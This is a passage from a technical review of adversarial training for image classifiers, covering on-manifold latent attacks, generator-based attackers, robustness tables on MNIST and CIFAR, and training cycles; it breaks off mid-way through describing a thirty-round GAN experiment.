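Generated examples tend to transfer poorly when the generator has trained against a single classifier and makes small changes, or when the target classifier is more accurate than the surrogate. Adversarial training of the target usually reduces transfer further. For example, AT-GAN's transfer rate on MNIST fell from 65% to between 17% and 28% against adversarially trained classifiers, although they had not trained on AT-GAN's images.

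## Adversarial training on examples from a fixed generative model

The adversarially trained classifiers in most of those transfer tests had trained on pixel changes, so the generated images were new to them. A trainer can instead use generated adversarial examples during training. The simplest way is to leave the generative model unchanged and repeat the latent search as the classifier learns:

1. Train a generative model on the training data, then fix its weights.
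2. Find the latent code $z_n$ of every training image $x_n$. The trainer does this only once, because the generative model no longer changes.
3. For each batch, run latent search against the classifier's current weights.
4. Decode the resulting codes and update the classifier on the decoded images, using the original labels.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat until training ends. Each search step passes through the decoder as well as the classifier, so it takes longer than a PGD step on the pixels.

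### From a pixel limit to a latent limit

Ordinary adversarial training searches for the worst change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel. Stutz and colleagues search for the worst change of code instead, limited to $\eta$:

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\;\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f_\theta(\mathrm{dec}(z_n+\zeta)),\,y_n\big)$$

On-manifold adversarial training differs from ordinary adversarial training only in its inner search, but that search covers very different images. From a code of ten numbers, the decoder can produce at most a ten-dimensional set of images within the 784-dimensional space of small greyscale images. Within that set, the search may change some pixels by far more than $\varepsilon$, for example by removing the collar from a pullover, but the decoder cannot produce most of the faint noise patterns that the pixel limit allows. Neither search covers all the images that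 the other does, so robustness to one kind of change does not guarantee robustness to the other.

The two-dimensional example from the section on latent search shows that latent training can leave a classifier just as sensitive to changes that move inputs away from the data. All data lie on the horizontal axis, and the classifier's score is $x_1+5x_2-0.5$. Suppose the true boundary is at 0, so the classifier is wrong between 0 and 0.5. Latent search finds these errors, and training on them moves the boundary towards 0. But the gradient for the coefficient of $x_2$ is proportional to $x_2$, which is 0 for every decoded point, so the coefficient stays at 5.

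If training corrects the boundary by changing only the constant, the new score is $x_1+5x_2$. The point $(1,0)$ is 1 away from the true boundary, but an attacker who can leave the line still needs to move it only about 0.196 to change the classifier's answer. Pixel-style training would include points above and below the line, and the classifier's errors on them would push the coefficient of $x_2$ towards 0. With a limit of 0.1, though, this training would test only short moves along the line, so a latent search with a limit of 0.3 might still find errors.

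### Better accuracy on ordinary images

Stutz and colleagues tested on-manifold training on their synthetic letters (FONTS), EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and faces, using training sets of different sizes. They plot averages over five classifiers for each size but do not give exact test errors.

On FONTS, on-manifold training clearly lowered the test error, especially with few training images. Most of the benefit remained when VAE-GANs replaced the exact decoder. The benefit was smaller but significant on EMNIST, and it shrank further on Fashion-MNIST and the faces because the VAE-GANs were less accurate.

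To test whether the VAE-GANs were the limiting factor, the researchers also trained without a generative model, searching instead for the worst combination of shift, shear, scaling and rotation for each image. This restored the improvement on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST and worked better than applying the same transformations at random. Random changes to the latent code were not effective either. The benefit therefore seems to come from searching for difficult images, provided the changes are realistic.

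The benefit disappeared when Stutz and colleagues used a single VAE-GAN for all classes. They reduced the limit on latent perturbations from 0.3 to 0.1 to keep each image in its labeled class, but the search still crossed class boundaries too often. Because some images then had the wrong label, test error was slightly higher than after ordinary training.

On-manifold training did not clearly improve robustness to PGD on the pixels. In the tests with fully connected networks, PGD succeeded on nearly 100% of images after every kind of training except pixel-based adversarial training. Training on both kinds of adversarial example gave results between the two, with better accuracy on ordinary images but less robustness than pixel-based training alone.

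### Whether on-manifold robustness is the same as generalisation

Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization", the ability to classify new data from the same source as the training data. An on-manifold adversarial example could have occurred in the test set, so a classifier that mislabels it makes an ordinary error. This explains why training on such examples improves test accuracy without removing sensitivity to noise that never occurs in the data.

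A classifier can still have a low test error and no on-manifold robustness, because test error is an average over images, while latent search looks for the worst image near each one. If a classifier mislabels 1% of the images in every latent neighbourhood, its test error is 1%, but a perfect search finds a mislabelled image every time.

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) report results close to this extreme in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*. They replaced every photograph in a dataset with the nearest output of a GAN, so all the data lie exactly on the GAN's manifold. An ordinary classifier labelled 74.72% of the test images correctly, but only 0.26% under latent search. Training on one-step latent attacks gave higher clean accuracy than training on five-step attacks (80.77% versus 78.10%), but lower accuracy under latent search (20.19% versus 27.53%).

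The errors that latent search finds are generalisation errors if the labels have not changed. Measuring how often the search finds such errors requires a separate test.

### Each kind of training fails against the other attack

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) compares the two kinds of training. It uses a conditional VAE, which also takes the class label as input, so one model can generate images of every class. The latent limit was 1 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The pixel limit was 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other two. The table gives accuracy in percent.

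| Data | Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.82 | 3.92 | 10.74 |
| MNIST | Pixel attacks | 98.73 | 95.51 | 15.53 |
| MNIST | Latent attacks | 98.63 | 2.11 | 96.78 |
| MNIST | Both | 98.45 | 95.70 | 96.03 |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 91.80 | 5.39 | 3.41 |
| CIFAR10 | Pixel attacks | 80.72 | 50.18 | 8.51 |
| CIFAR10 | Latent attacks | 78.93 | 3.21 | 26.66 |
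| CIFAR10 | Both | 79.21 | 49.77 | 28.54 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.26 | 7.31 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | Pixel attacks | 50.85 | 27.27 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent attacks | 45.21 | 1.21 | 10.75 |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 48.34 | 25.55 | 10.12 |

Latent training gave almost no protection against PGD on the pixels. On all three datasets, the latent-trained classifier was slightly less accurate under PGD than one with ordinary training, but both accuracies were so close to zero that the difference is weak evidence about which is more robust. Pixel training helped only a little against latent attacks.

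On photographs, latent training also gave weak protection against the attack used in training. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was right 10.75% of the time under that attack.

The MNIST accuracies are much higher, but partly misleading. After latent training, accuracy was 99.66% under a one-step latent attack, higher than the 98.63% without any attack. This is possible because the attacked digits are VAE outputs, while the clean ones are real. The conditional VAE receives the digit's label, so it may redraw an ambiguous 4 as a clear one before the attack begins, and the redrawn digit can be easier to classify than the original even after the attack.

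On CIFAR10 the VAE has the opposite effect. Xiao, Yang and colleagues found that even small changes to a code blurred the picture, so they limited changes to 0.1. Some of the errors under latent attack may therefore come from blur alone, and their tables don't give accuracy on unattacked reconstructions. Blur could also explain why latent training lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR10 photographs by nearly 13 percentage points, since the classifier learned from blurred pictures and then had to classify sharp ones. Latent training had improved accuracy for Stutz and colleagues.

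Another of their experiments supports this explanation. Instead of using the VAE, they altered the original photographs only along the directions in which images of the same class vary most. Training on these altered photographs gave up to 96.17% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, which they describe as better than ordinary training, but it did not make the classifier more robust to unrestricted pixel attacks.

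They also conclude that on-manifold attacks are stronger than pixel attacks, but this depends on how much each attack is allowed to change. Against ordinary classifiers, the on-manifold attack was stronger on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but weaker on MNIST. A limit of 0.1 on a latent code can't be compared directly with a limit of 8/255 on a pixel, so different limits could reverse the result.

### Why the two kinds of training differ

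Xiao, Yang and colleagues also study a simplified case in which the data follow a Gaussian distribution. Training fits a Gaussian to the attacked data, and the classifier uses its variances. If the data have variance $\lambda$ in some direction, pixel training increases the fitted variance by the factor

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{c\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{c\lambda}}$$

where $c$ is the penalty on the size of the attacker's change. For latent training, $1/(c\lambda)$ becomes $1/c$ if the data lie exactly on the generative model's manifold. A step of the same size in the code moves the data further in directions where they vary more, and this cancels the dependence on $\lambda$.

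For example, if $c$ is 50 and the data have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.04 in another, pixel training increases the larger variance by 1% and the smaller one by 87%. It therefore adapts the classifier mainly to directions in which real images hardly differ. Latent training increases both variances by 4% and adapts the classifier only to directions in which the images vary.

Images attacked after each kind of training showed the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR10. The largest variances grew with latent training and the smallest with pixel training. The formulas leave out much of a real classifier, but they agree with the accuracy table.

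### Training on both kinds of attack

Lin and colleagues combine the two losses in what they call Dual Manifold Adversarial Training (DMAT):

$$\min_\theta\sum_n\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_n)+\delta),y_n\big)+\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty\le\eta}L\big(f_\theta(g(w_n+\lambda)),y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $g$ is the part of a StyleGAN that generates the image, $w_n$ is the code of a training image, and $\lambda$ is the change to that code. For each image, the trainer runs one attack on the pixels and another on the code, then updates the classifier on both resulting images.

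The photographs come from ten broad classes of ImageNet. Lin and colleagues selected 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing, trained the StyleGAN on the training photographs, and looked for the latent code that best reproduced each photograph. They call the reproductions On-Manifold ImageNet. The pixel limit was 4/255 and the latent limit was 0.02. Training used five attack steps (one in the one-step version), and testing used 50. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent.

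| Training | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD on codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel attacks | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Xiao, Yang and colleagues repeat most of these figures under the name "ImageNet", but they mistakenly give the five-step latent classifier's accuracy under PGD as 0.03%. Lin and colleagues' table lists 0.25% for that classifier and 0.03% for the one-step version. With either accuracy, latent training gave no useful protection against pixel attacks.

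DMAT was nearly as robust to PGD on the pixels as pixel training alone, and it was much more accurate under latent attack and on clean images. But its accuracy under latent attack was 7 percentage points lower than that of five-step latent training. The comparison may also favour DMAT slightly, because DMAT used two attacked versions of each image at every step while the other methods used one.

DMAT's accuracy is at most 20.53% against an attacker who can choose whichever attack works on each image, because that is its accuracy under the latent attack alone. The corresponding limits are 7.23% for pixel training and 0.25% for five-step latent training. An attacker who changed the latent code and the pixels together might do better, and DMAT does not train on such combined changes.

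Lin and colleagues also tried attacks that none of the classifiers had trained on, including artificial fog, snow and JPEG compression. DMAT improved accuracy by about 10% over pixel training against fog and $L_2$-limited pixel changes. They report similar gains on the original photographs, which do not lie on the StyleGAN's manifold, so the benefit does not depend on testing with generated images.

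Both research groups' latent-space tests use the same generative model for training and attack, so they measure how well a classifier resists new searches through that model. An attacker with a different VAE or GAN could find other images, and the tables do not include results for such attacks.

### Searching for pairs of images

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, look for two codes instead of changing the code of a given image. The attacker wants the decoded images to be close together but the classifier's outputs to be as different as possible:

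$$\max_{z,z'}L\big(f(G(z)),f(G(z'))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|G(z)-G(z')\|_2\le 2r+2\varepsilon$$

Here $r$ is the largest distance between a real image and the nearest output of the generative model $G$. To see where the limit comes from, suppose an attacker changes a real image $x$ to $x'$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Then $x$ is within $r$ of some output $G(z)$, and $x'$ is within $r+\varepsilon$ of some output $G(z')$. The distance from $G(z)$ to $G(z')$ is therefore at most $r+\varepsilon+(r+\varepsilon)=2(r+\varepsilon)$.

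Jalal and colleagues first used latent search to break DefenseGAN, a defence that replaces each input with a nearby GAN output before classifying it. Earlier researchers had reduced DefenseGAN's accuracy to 55%. A version of latent search that starts from a real image reduced it to 3% with the same limit on changes to the image.

They then put the pair search into training. The loss is a weighted average of the worst disagreement between two nearby outputs and the ordinary loss on real images. The disagreement term compares two outputs, so it needs no label for either. The search can also use images not near any training example, which should make it more thorough than searching around the training images.

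Jalal and colleagues argue that protecting the classifier against these pairs also protects it against changes to real images, but the distance calculation does not show this if the classifier receives $x'$ directly. In the two-dimensional example, the original classifier gives $(1,0)$ and $(1,-0.11)$ different labels, but the nearest decoder output to both is $(1,0)$. Searching for pairs on the line near that point would not reveal the change of label. The argument works better for a defence like DefenseGAN, which classifies the nearest decoder output instead of the image.

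In practice, the pair search alternates with ordinary adversarial training on pixels. On MNIST, the resulting classifier was 96.26% accurate under white-box attacks with an $L_2$ limit of 1.5, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method, TRADES, which is another form of pixel-based adversarial training. The attacks in this test start from real test images, so the figures do not depend on the quality of the generative model. Latent training may therefore help against pixel attacks when combined with pixel training, although this was tested on small, simple images.

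Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that if the generative model is poor, $r$ has to be large, and the search can find pairs that are too far apart or do not resemble real data. If a pair of digits straddles a true class boundary, the two should get different labels, but this loss pushes the classifier to treat them alike. A pair search of this kind produced the digits that changed class in Morlock and Wang's tests.

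### Retraining on AdvFoolGen's images

A less demanding test is to generate a set of adversarial images once, add it to the training data and retrain the classifier. Ding and colleagues did this with AdvFoolGen, their VAE-GAN attack, and argue that its images still fool a classifier after it is retrained. They also tested several other defences on CIFAR10. The table gives the fooling ratio in percent after each defence.

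| Attack | Retraining | "Adv Training" | 3-bit colour | 8-bit colour | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.8 | 35.9 | 18.2 | 16.2 | 18.6 |
| Iterative FGSM | 8.2 | 39.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 13.1 |
| DeepFool | 9.9 | 26.5 | 14.6 | 14.1 | 14.8 |
| C&W | 9.2 | 41.3 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 15.7 |
| GAP | 8.9 | 9.0 | 15.0 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
| AdvFoolGen | 27.3–58.1 | 59.6–65.3 | 37.1–52.8 | 24.8–35.4 | 24.4–50.6 |

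After retraining, AdvFoolGen still had a fooling ratio of 27.3% to 58.1%, while the other attacks were below 10%. But Ding and colleagues used only 5,000 adversarial images to retrain against AdvFoolGen. For the other attacks, they used as many adversarial images as original ones, and CIFAR10 has 50,000 training images.

They also had to decide how to label AdvFoolGen's images, many of which have no clear class. They tried three schemes:

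- Each image kept the label of its original, so the classifier still had 10 classes.
- Each class had a separate counterpart for its AdvFoolGen images, which made 20 classes.
- All AdvFoolGen images went into one new class, which made 11.

With 10 or 20 classes, the classifier reached only about 25% accuracy on AdvFoolGen's test images and became much worse on ordinary ones. With 11 classes, it recognised about 95% of the AdvFoolGen images, and accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 92.42% to 88.05%. Ding and colleagues used the 11-class version for all of AdvFoolGen's results in the table.

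The new class changes what counts as fooling the classifier. An AdvFoolGen image counts as fooling the classifier whenever it is not put in the new class, even if it still shows a ship and the classifier correctly labels it "ship". For the other attacks, a correct label would normally count as a failure. The new class also trains the classifier to detect AdvFoolGen's images, which is different from learning to recognize what they show.

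The 95% recognition rate seems to contradict the table, because it implies a fooling ratio of about 5%. The table's higher fooling ratios probably come from images made by versions of the generator saved at other points in its training. Ding and colleagues say that a classifier trained on images from one epoch is still easy to fool with images from another. Adding images from more epochs did not solve this, and accuracy fell on both AdvFoolGen's images and ordinary ones.

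The low figures for the other attacks are weak evidence that retraining stopped them. Ding and colleagues explain C&W's result by its images overfitting the original classifier, which suggests that they reused old images or made new ones against that classifier. C&W has no fixed limit on the size of its changes, so a new attack on the retrained classifier would probably succeed. The test compares how well ready-made images still fool the classifier after retraining, and AdvFoolGen has an advantage because it can supply images from several generators.

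The "Adv Training" column is harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues cite the method of Mądry and colleagues, which trains on PGD examples, but do not say which examples they used. A classifier trained only on PGD examples would have had no AdvFoolGen images from which to learn the new class, so almost every image should have counted as fooling it. The reported ratio was about 60% to 65%, so either the training included AdvFoolGen's images or the column uses another definition of success. The column therefore cannot show whether adversarial training against AdvFoolGen works.

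CIFAR10 images already have 8 bits per colour, so the defence in the 8-bit column should be almost the same as plain retraining. Yet AdvFoolGen's highest ratio was 35.4% with that defence and 58.1% with plain retraining, which gives some idea of how much the results vary.

### Generated images that are not attacks

A generative model can also supply additional clean images for ordinary adversarial training, which still uses PGD to attack their pixels. In the two-dimensional example, this adds points on the line and trains the classifier on small moves around them in every direction. It should therefore reduce the coefficient of $x_2$, which latent training leaves at 5. Since the early 2020s, researchers have often used images from diffusion models in this way to improve robustness to pixel attacks. Their success is not evidence that training on generated adversarial examples works. Stutz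 and colleagues similarly distinguish their method from data augmentation with GANs, which generates training images without trying to make the classifier misclassify them.

Other researchers use generative models to represent natural changes in the data. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) describes the worst-case training of Jalal and colleagues as a foundation for its method, but its generative models learn natural variation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also distinguishes natural variation from synthetic changes made to fool a network.

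*Learning from Attacks* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2022) attacks a VAE. It trains a generator to alter images so that the VAE reconstructs them badly, then trains a classifier on the altered images with their original labels. In the last stage, the generator and the classifier train together, and the generator is also trained to help the classifier.

In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained with this method reached 84.34% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images, compared with 83.00% for one trained on the original images. Another of their tables gives 81.70% for the same kind of classifier trained on the original images. The two baselines differ by 1.30 percentage points, about as much as the 1.34-point gain over the higher one. Zheng and colleagues judge their trained classifiers by accuracy on clean images, so the improvement does not show that the classifiers became harder to attack.

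## Adversarial training against a generator that keeps learning

A classifier that has trained on the images of one attack generator may still fail against a later version of the same generator, as happened with AdvFoolGen. A trainer can therefore keep the generator in the training loop and update it whenever the classifier changes. For each batch of images, alternating training goes like this:

1. The generator produces a change for every image in the batch.
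2. The trainer adds the changes to the images and computes the classifier's loss for the original labels.
3. The gradient of that loss passes back through the classifier to the generator. The trainer changes only the generator's weights, to raise the loss.
4. The updated generator produces new changes for the same images.
5. The trainer changes only the classifier's weights, to lower the loss on the newly attacked images and often on the clean ones too.

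The classifier receives only images, as it will when deployed. Each generator update uses the current classifier's gradient, so the generator has white-box access to the classifier throughout training.

### Two networks trained from scratch

Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, write the two goals as one formula:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\;\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)$$

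Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the classifier and the generator. The generator's outputs lie between −1 and 1, so no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The weight $\lambda$, which they set to 1, balances attacked images against clean ones.

PGD searches for each image separately, but one set of generator weights has to serve them all, so

$$\max_\phi\sum_i L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\varepsilon G_\phi(x_i)),y_i\big)\;\le\;\sum_i\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),y_i\big)$$

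Training lowers the left side, but robustness to PGD depends on the right side, so a classifier can resist the generator it was trained against and still fail against PGD.

Wang and Yu found that the classifier tended to overpower the generator, so on each batch they took five generator gradient steps for every classifier step, and 25 on MNIST. Each generator step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier, so on MNIST their method runs the classifier more often than training with 10-step PGD does.

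They compared their classifiers with three others: one with ordinary training, one trained on PGD examples, and one trained on adversarial examples computed in advance by attacking an undefended classifier with FGSM and PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent. Attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.3 on MNIST, 0.05 on SVHN and 8/256 on CIFAR10.

| Data | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
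|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.40 | 23.70 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | Ready-made examples | 98.65 | 2.52 | 0.00 |
| MNIST | PGD | 98.70 | 95.46 | 92.92 |
| MNIST | Generator | 99.32 | 94.66 | 87.09 |
| SVHN | Ready-made examples | 95.30 | 79.16 | 2.74 |
| SVHN | Generator | 96.34 | 91.51 | 37.97 |
| CIFAR10 | Ordinary | 91.59 | 57.31 | 1.32 |
| CIFAR10 | Ready-made examples | 87.17 | 57.91 | 11.35 |
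| CIFAR10 | PGD | 75.30 | 47.63 | 41.16 |
| CIFAR10 | Generator | 91.08 | 72.81 | 44.28 |

Training on the ready-made examples gave little or no protection against PGD, even though PGD had produced some of them. Training on the generator's perturbations gave much more, probably because the generator could adapt to the classifier as it changed.

On CIFAR10, the generator-trained classifier was also slightly more accurate under PGD than the PGD-trained one, and far more accurate on clean images. But the PGD-trained classifier was a weak baseline. Mądry and colleagues reached about 87% accuracy on clean images and 47% under PGD with a larger network. Wang and Yu say the ranking of the methods was similar with wider networks.

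Wang and Yu also varied what the generator received. One version got the image, another only random noise, and a third only the class label, so it could learn just ten fixed patterns, one per class. The best image-based generator cut the accuracy of an undefended CIFAR10 classifier to 6%, the label-based one to 11% and the noise-based one to 45%. Classifiers trained against the different generators varied much less, with accuracies between 33% and 38% under PGD, all below the 44.28% of the main experiment. Wang and Yu suspect that step sizes and the number of updates matter more than the generator's architecture.

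### Giving the generator the classifier's gradient

A generator that receives only the image can stop fooling the classifier when the classifier changes. In the two-dimensional example from the section on latent search, the generator can fool a classifier with the score $x_1+5x_2-0.5$ by moving positive points down. If training then changes the score to $x_1-5x_2-0.5$, moving points down raises the score, and the generator has to learn a different movement. If the generator also receives the gradient of the loss, it can learn to move each point in whichever direction raises the loss, which still works after the classifier changes.

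Lee and colleagues (2017) used the gradient in this way in their Generative Adversarial Trainer. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) reports that they replaced the sign step of FGSM with a generator that turns the gradient into a change, limited by an $L_2$ penalty. The classifier then trained on both clean and attacked images. Wang and Yu object that the two networks optimise related but different objectives, so they are not solving a single game. The classifier's weights also affect the generator's input, which complicates the updates. Baytaş and Deb give no accuracy figures for this method in their table comparing robust classifiers.

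Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, tested directly whether the gradient helps. Their method, L2L (learning to learn), treats the generator as a learned replacement for PGD. They tried three versions:

- The naive attacker receives only the image.
- The gradient attacker receives the image and the gradient of the loss at that image.
- The two-step attacker applies the gradient attacker twice, with a fresh gradient at the altered image.

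With the gradient attacker, each batch takes three forward passes. The first gives the gradient, the second runs the generator, and the third gives the classifier's loss on the attacked images, which is used to update both networks. The next table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a pixel limit of 0.031, using the worst of five runs for each L2L classifier. The CIFAR-10 figures for PGD-trained classifiers come from Mądry and colleagues.

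| Data | Training | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | PGD | 87.30 | 47.04 | – |
| CIFAR10 | Naive attacker | 94.53 | 0.01 | – |
| CIFAR10 | Gradient attacker | 85.84 | 51.17 | 47.72 |
| CIFAR10 | Two-step attacker | 85.35 | 54.32 | 52.12 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 62.68 | 23.75 | 22.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | Gradient attacker | 62.18 | 28.67 | 26.69 |
| CIFAR-100 | Two-step attacker | 60.95 | 31.03 | 29.75 |

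The CIFAR-100 comparison is fairer because Jiang and colleagues trained all the classifiers themselves. There, training against the two-step attacker gained about 7 percentage points over PGD training and lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

The naive attacker's result, 0.01%, is hard to reconcile with the 44.28% that Wang and Yu reached with a generator that also saw only images. Jiang and colleagues attribute their result to the missing gradient, but Wang and Yu's result suggests this is not the whole explanation. Wang and Yu gave the generator several steps per batch, trained on clean images as well, added a penalty that steadies the training, and tested with a shorter PGD attack. Neither paper tests these differences separately. The naive classifier's clean accuracy was as high as ordinary training usually gives, so its generator may have been too weak to change the classifier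 much.

L2L also provides evidence that a generator can save time in adversarial training, even when the time spent updating it is included. One pass through the CIFAR10 training data took 1,311 seconds with 10-step PGD, 805 with the two-step attacker, 618 with the gradient attacker and 107 with no attack. These savings over PGD are much smaller than the speedups that attack papers report for generators that have already been trained.

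Jang and colleagues (2019) extended L2L with a generator that takes the image, the gradient and random noise, then reprocesses its own output several times to strengthen the attack. An extra loss rewards it for producing different changes from different noise. The classifier had 78.91% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images and 39.69% under 10-step PGD. Baytaş and Deb write that this method improved on L2L, but in their table its accuracy under 100-step PGD is 38.39%, compared with 52.12% for L2L. Their claim may come from a comparison on a different network.

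Rob-GAN also trains a GAN together with a robust classifier, but it generates the attacks with PGD and uses the GAN to supply additional training images. Its results therefore do not show whether a classifier can become robust by training against a learned attack.

### Tests with stronger attacks

A defence can do well against PGD because the attack stopped too early or followed misleading gradients. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) addresses this with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image. Two are improved forms of PGD, one searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and the last, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses no gradients. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. In 13 of 49 tests, AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy by more than 10 percentage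 points, and in 8 of those by more than 30.

The accuracy of Jang and colleagues' classifier fell from a reported 37.40% to 34.95% on CIFAR10, and from 94.61% to 87.99% on MNIST, where Square Attack caused almost all of the drop. In the same tests, the PGD-trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% on CIFAR10 and 88.50% on MNIST. Training against this generator therefore produced real robustness, about equal to that from PGD training on MNIST and clearly lower on CIFAR10, although the networks may have differed in size. The best CIFAR10 classifier in that evaluation scored 59.53%.

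The highest L2L figures are much less certain. They come from a second experiment, in which Jiang and colleagues combined L2L with adversarial interpolation, which pulls an image's internal features towards those of another image and softens its label. This classifier had 91.65% accuracy on clean CIFAR10 images and 79.20% under 100-step PGD. But the original interpolation method's reported accuracy of 68.7% fell to 36.45% under AutoAttack. That evaluation did not include the L2L version, which may have the same weakness.

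In Baytaş and Deb's example, longer attacks alone expose the problem. Their generator turns 640 random numbers into a change to the image, without using the image or the gradient. It is trained to maximise the optimal transport distance between clean and attacked images, which is the smallest total difference achievable by matching the classifier's internal features for one set of images with those for the other. The classifier is trained to label the attacked images correctly and keep this distance small. The next table compares this classifier with a PGD-trained one on CIFAR10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel.

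| Attack | Generator-trained | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.17 | 87.25 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 65.24 | 47.33 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 57.50 | 45.91 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.62 | 45.29 |
| C&W, 20 steps | 41.21 | 46.99 |
| C&W, 100 steps | 27.54 | 46.54 |
| AdvGAN | 72.44 | 84.98 |

The PGD-trained classifier's accuracy barely changed as the attacks grew longer, while the other classifier lost more than half of the accuracy it had shown under shorter attacks. The second classifier's true robust accuracy is at most 27.54%, and Baytaş and Deb's claim that it is more robust than the PGD-trained one does not hold for CIFAR10.

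For the last row, which is especially relevant to generated attacks, Baytaş and Deb trained a new AdvGAN against each finished classifier and reported the version that fooled it most often. Training on PGD protected better against AdvGAN than training against their own generator did. The same was true on SVHN (88.10% versus 82.67%) and, by less than a percentage point, on CIFAR-100. Training a classifier to resist one generator therefore doesn't guarantee that it will resist another, even when both produce small pixel changes.

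### Cycling

Alternating training can also cycle. Suppose again that the classifier's score is $x_1+5x_2-0.5$. The attack lowers $x_2$ by 0.3 for positive points and raises it by 0.3 for negative points. In the attacked data, a low $x_2$ goes with a positive label, so training on that data pushes the coefficient of $x_2$ below zero, perhaps to −5. The attack then reverses both shifts, and the next round of training pushes the coefficient back up. After each round, the classifier labels the latest attacked points correctly, but it never becomes robust.

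If the classifier trained on both attacks together, $x_2$ would not help predict the label, and its coefficient would move towards 0, where neither attack works. The cycle therefore depends on earlier attacks dropping out of the training data. When the generator stops producing an attack, the classifier no longer trains on examples of it and can lose its defence against it. The generator may later learn the attack again.

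Hamm and Mehra (2017) measured the classifier's half of this process in *Machine vs Machine*. They attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, retrained it on equal numbers of clean and newly attacked images, and repeated this for 80 rounds. They then tested classifiers from various rounds against attacks from other rounds. The table shows the error rates in percent when the attack could change each pixel by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

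| Classifier | First attack | Second attack | 80th attack | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3 | 21.5 | 8.9 | 93.3 |
| After round 1 | 1.1 | 81.6 | 6.7 | 81.6 |
| After round 2 | 90.4 | 1.0 | 8.2 | 84.0 |
| After round 80 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 13.1 |

After the first round, the classifier misread only 1.1% of the images from the first attack. After retraining on the second attack, it misread 90.4% of them, almost as many as before any defence. By round 80, these swings in error had mostly died down at this limit. At twice the limit they had not, and the classifier from round 80 misread 3.1% of images from a new attack but 68.8% of those from the first.

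The experiment shows that a classifier can lose a defence when its training data contain only the latest attack. It does not show that a generator loses attacks, because FGSM has no weights to change. FGSM is also a weak test of robustness. A small attack network that Hamm and Mehra trained against the classifier from round 80 fooled it on every image at the limit used in the table.

They also trained a classifier and an attack network in turn, and tried to prevent cycling with a penalty. If $F$ is the loss that the two networks compete over, the classifier minimises

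$$F(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\big\|\nabla_\phi F(\theta,\phi)\big\|^2$$

A gradient step of size $\sigma$ by the attack network raises $F$ by about $\sigma\|\nabla_\phi F\|^2$. The penalty therefore steers training away from classifier weights that work against the current attack but lose that gain after the attack network's next update. Wang and Yu use the same kind of penalty and explain that without it the two networks can zigzag and converge slowly.

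On MNIST, the penalty made little difference at small pixel limits. At the largest limit, 0.2 on the usual scale, a newly trained attack network fooled the classifier trained without the penalty on 89.7% of images and the one trained with it on 36.4%. The penalty may have prevented cycling, but Hamm and Mehra did not test those classifiers against attack networks from earlier in training. On CIFAR10, they report similar results with and without the penalty, and FGSM-type attacks still worked very well against both classifiers.

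The other evidence of cycling with trained generators is also indirect. Jiang and colleagues argue that a poor solution to the attacker's problem can send the classifier's weights in the wrong direction and trap training in a loop. They illustrate this with a diagram rather than measurements from their own networks.

### Thirty rounds against a fine-tuned GAN

The generators above can change each pixel only slightly. Dunn and colleagues repeated adversarial training against their fine-tuned GAN, which draws whole digits and has no such limit. They used the MNIST network architecture of Mądry and colleagues, and each round had four steps:

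1. Starting from the pretrained GAN, fine-tune the generator for 5,000 steps to fool the current classifier.
2. Generate 80,000 adversarial digits and add them to a pool that keeps the digits from all earlier rounds.
3. Train the classifier on the whole pool 30 times over, until its accuracy is almost 100%.
4. Return the GAN to its pretrained weights.

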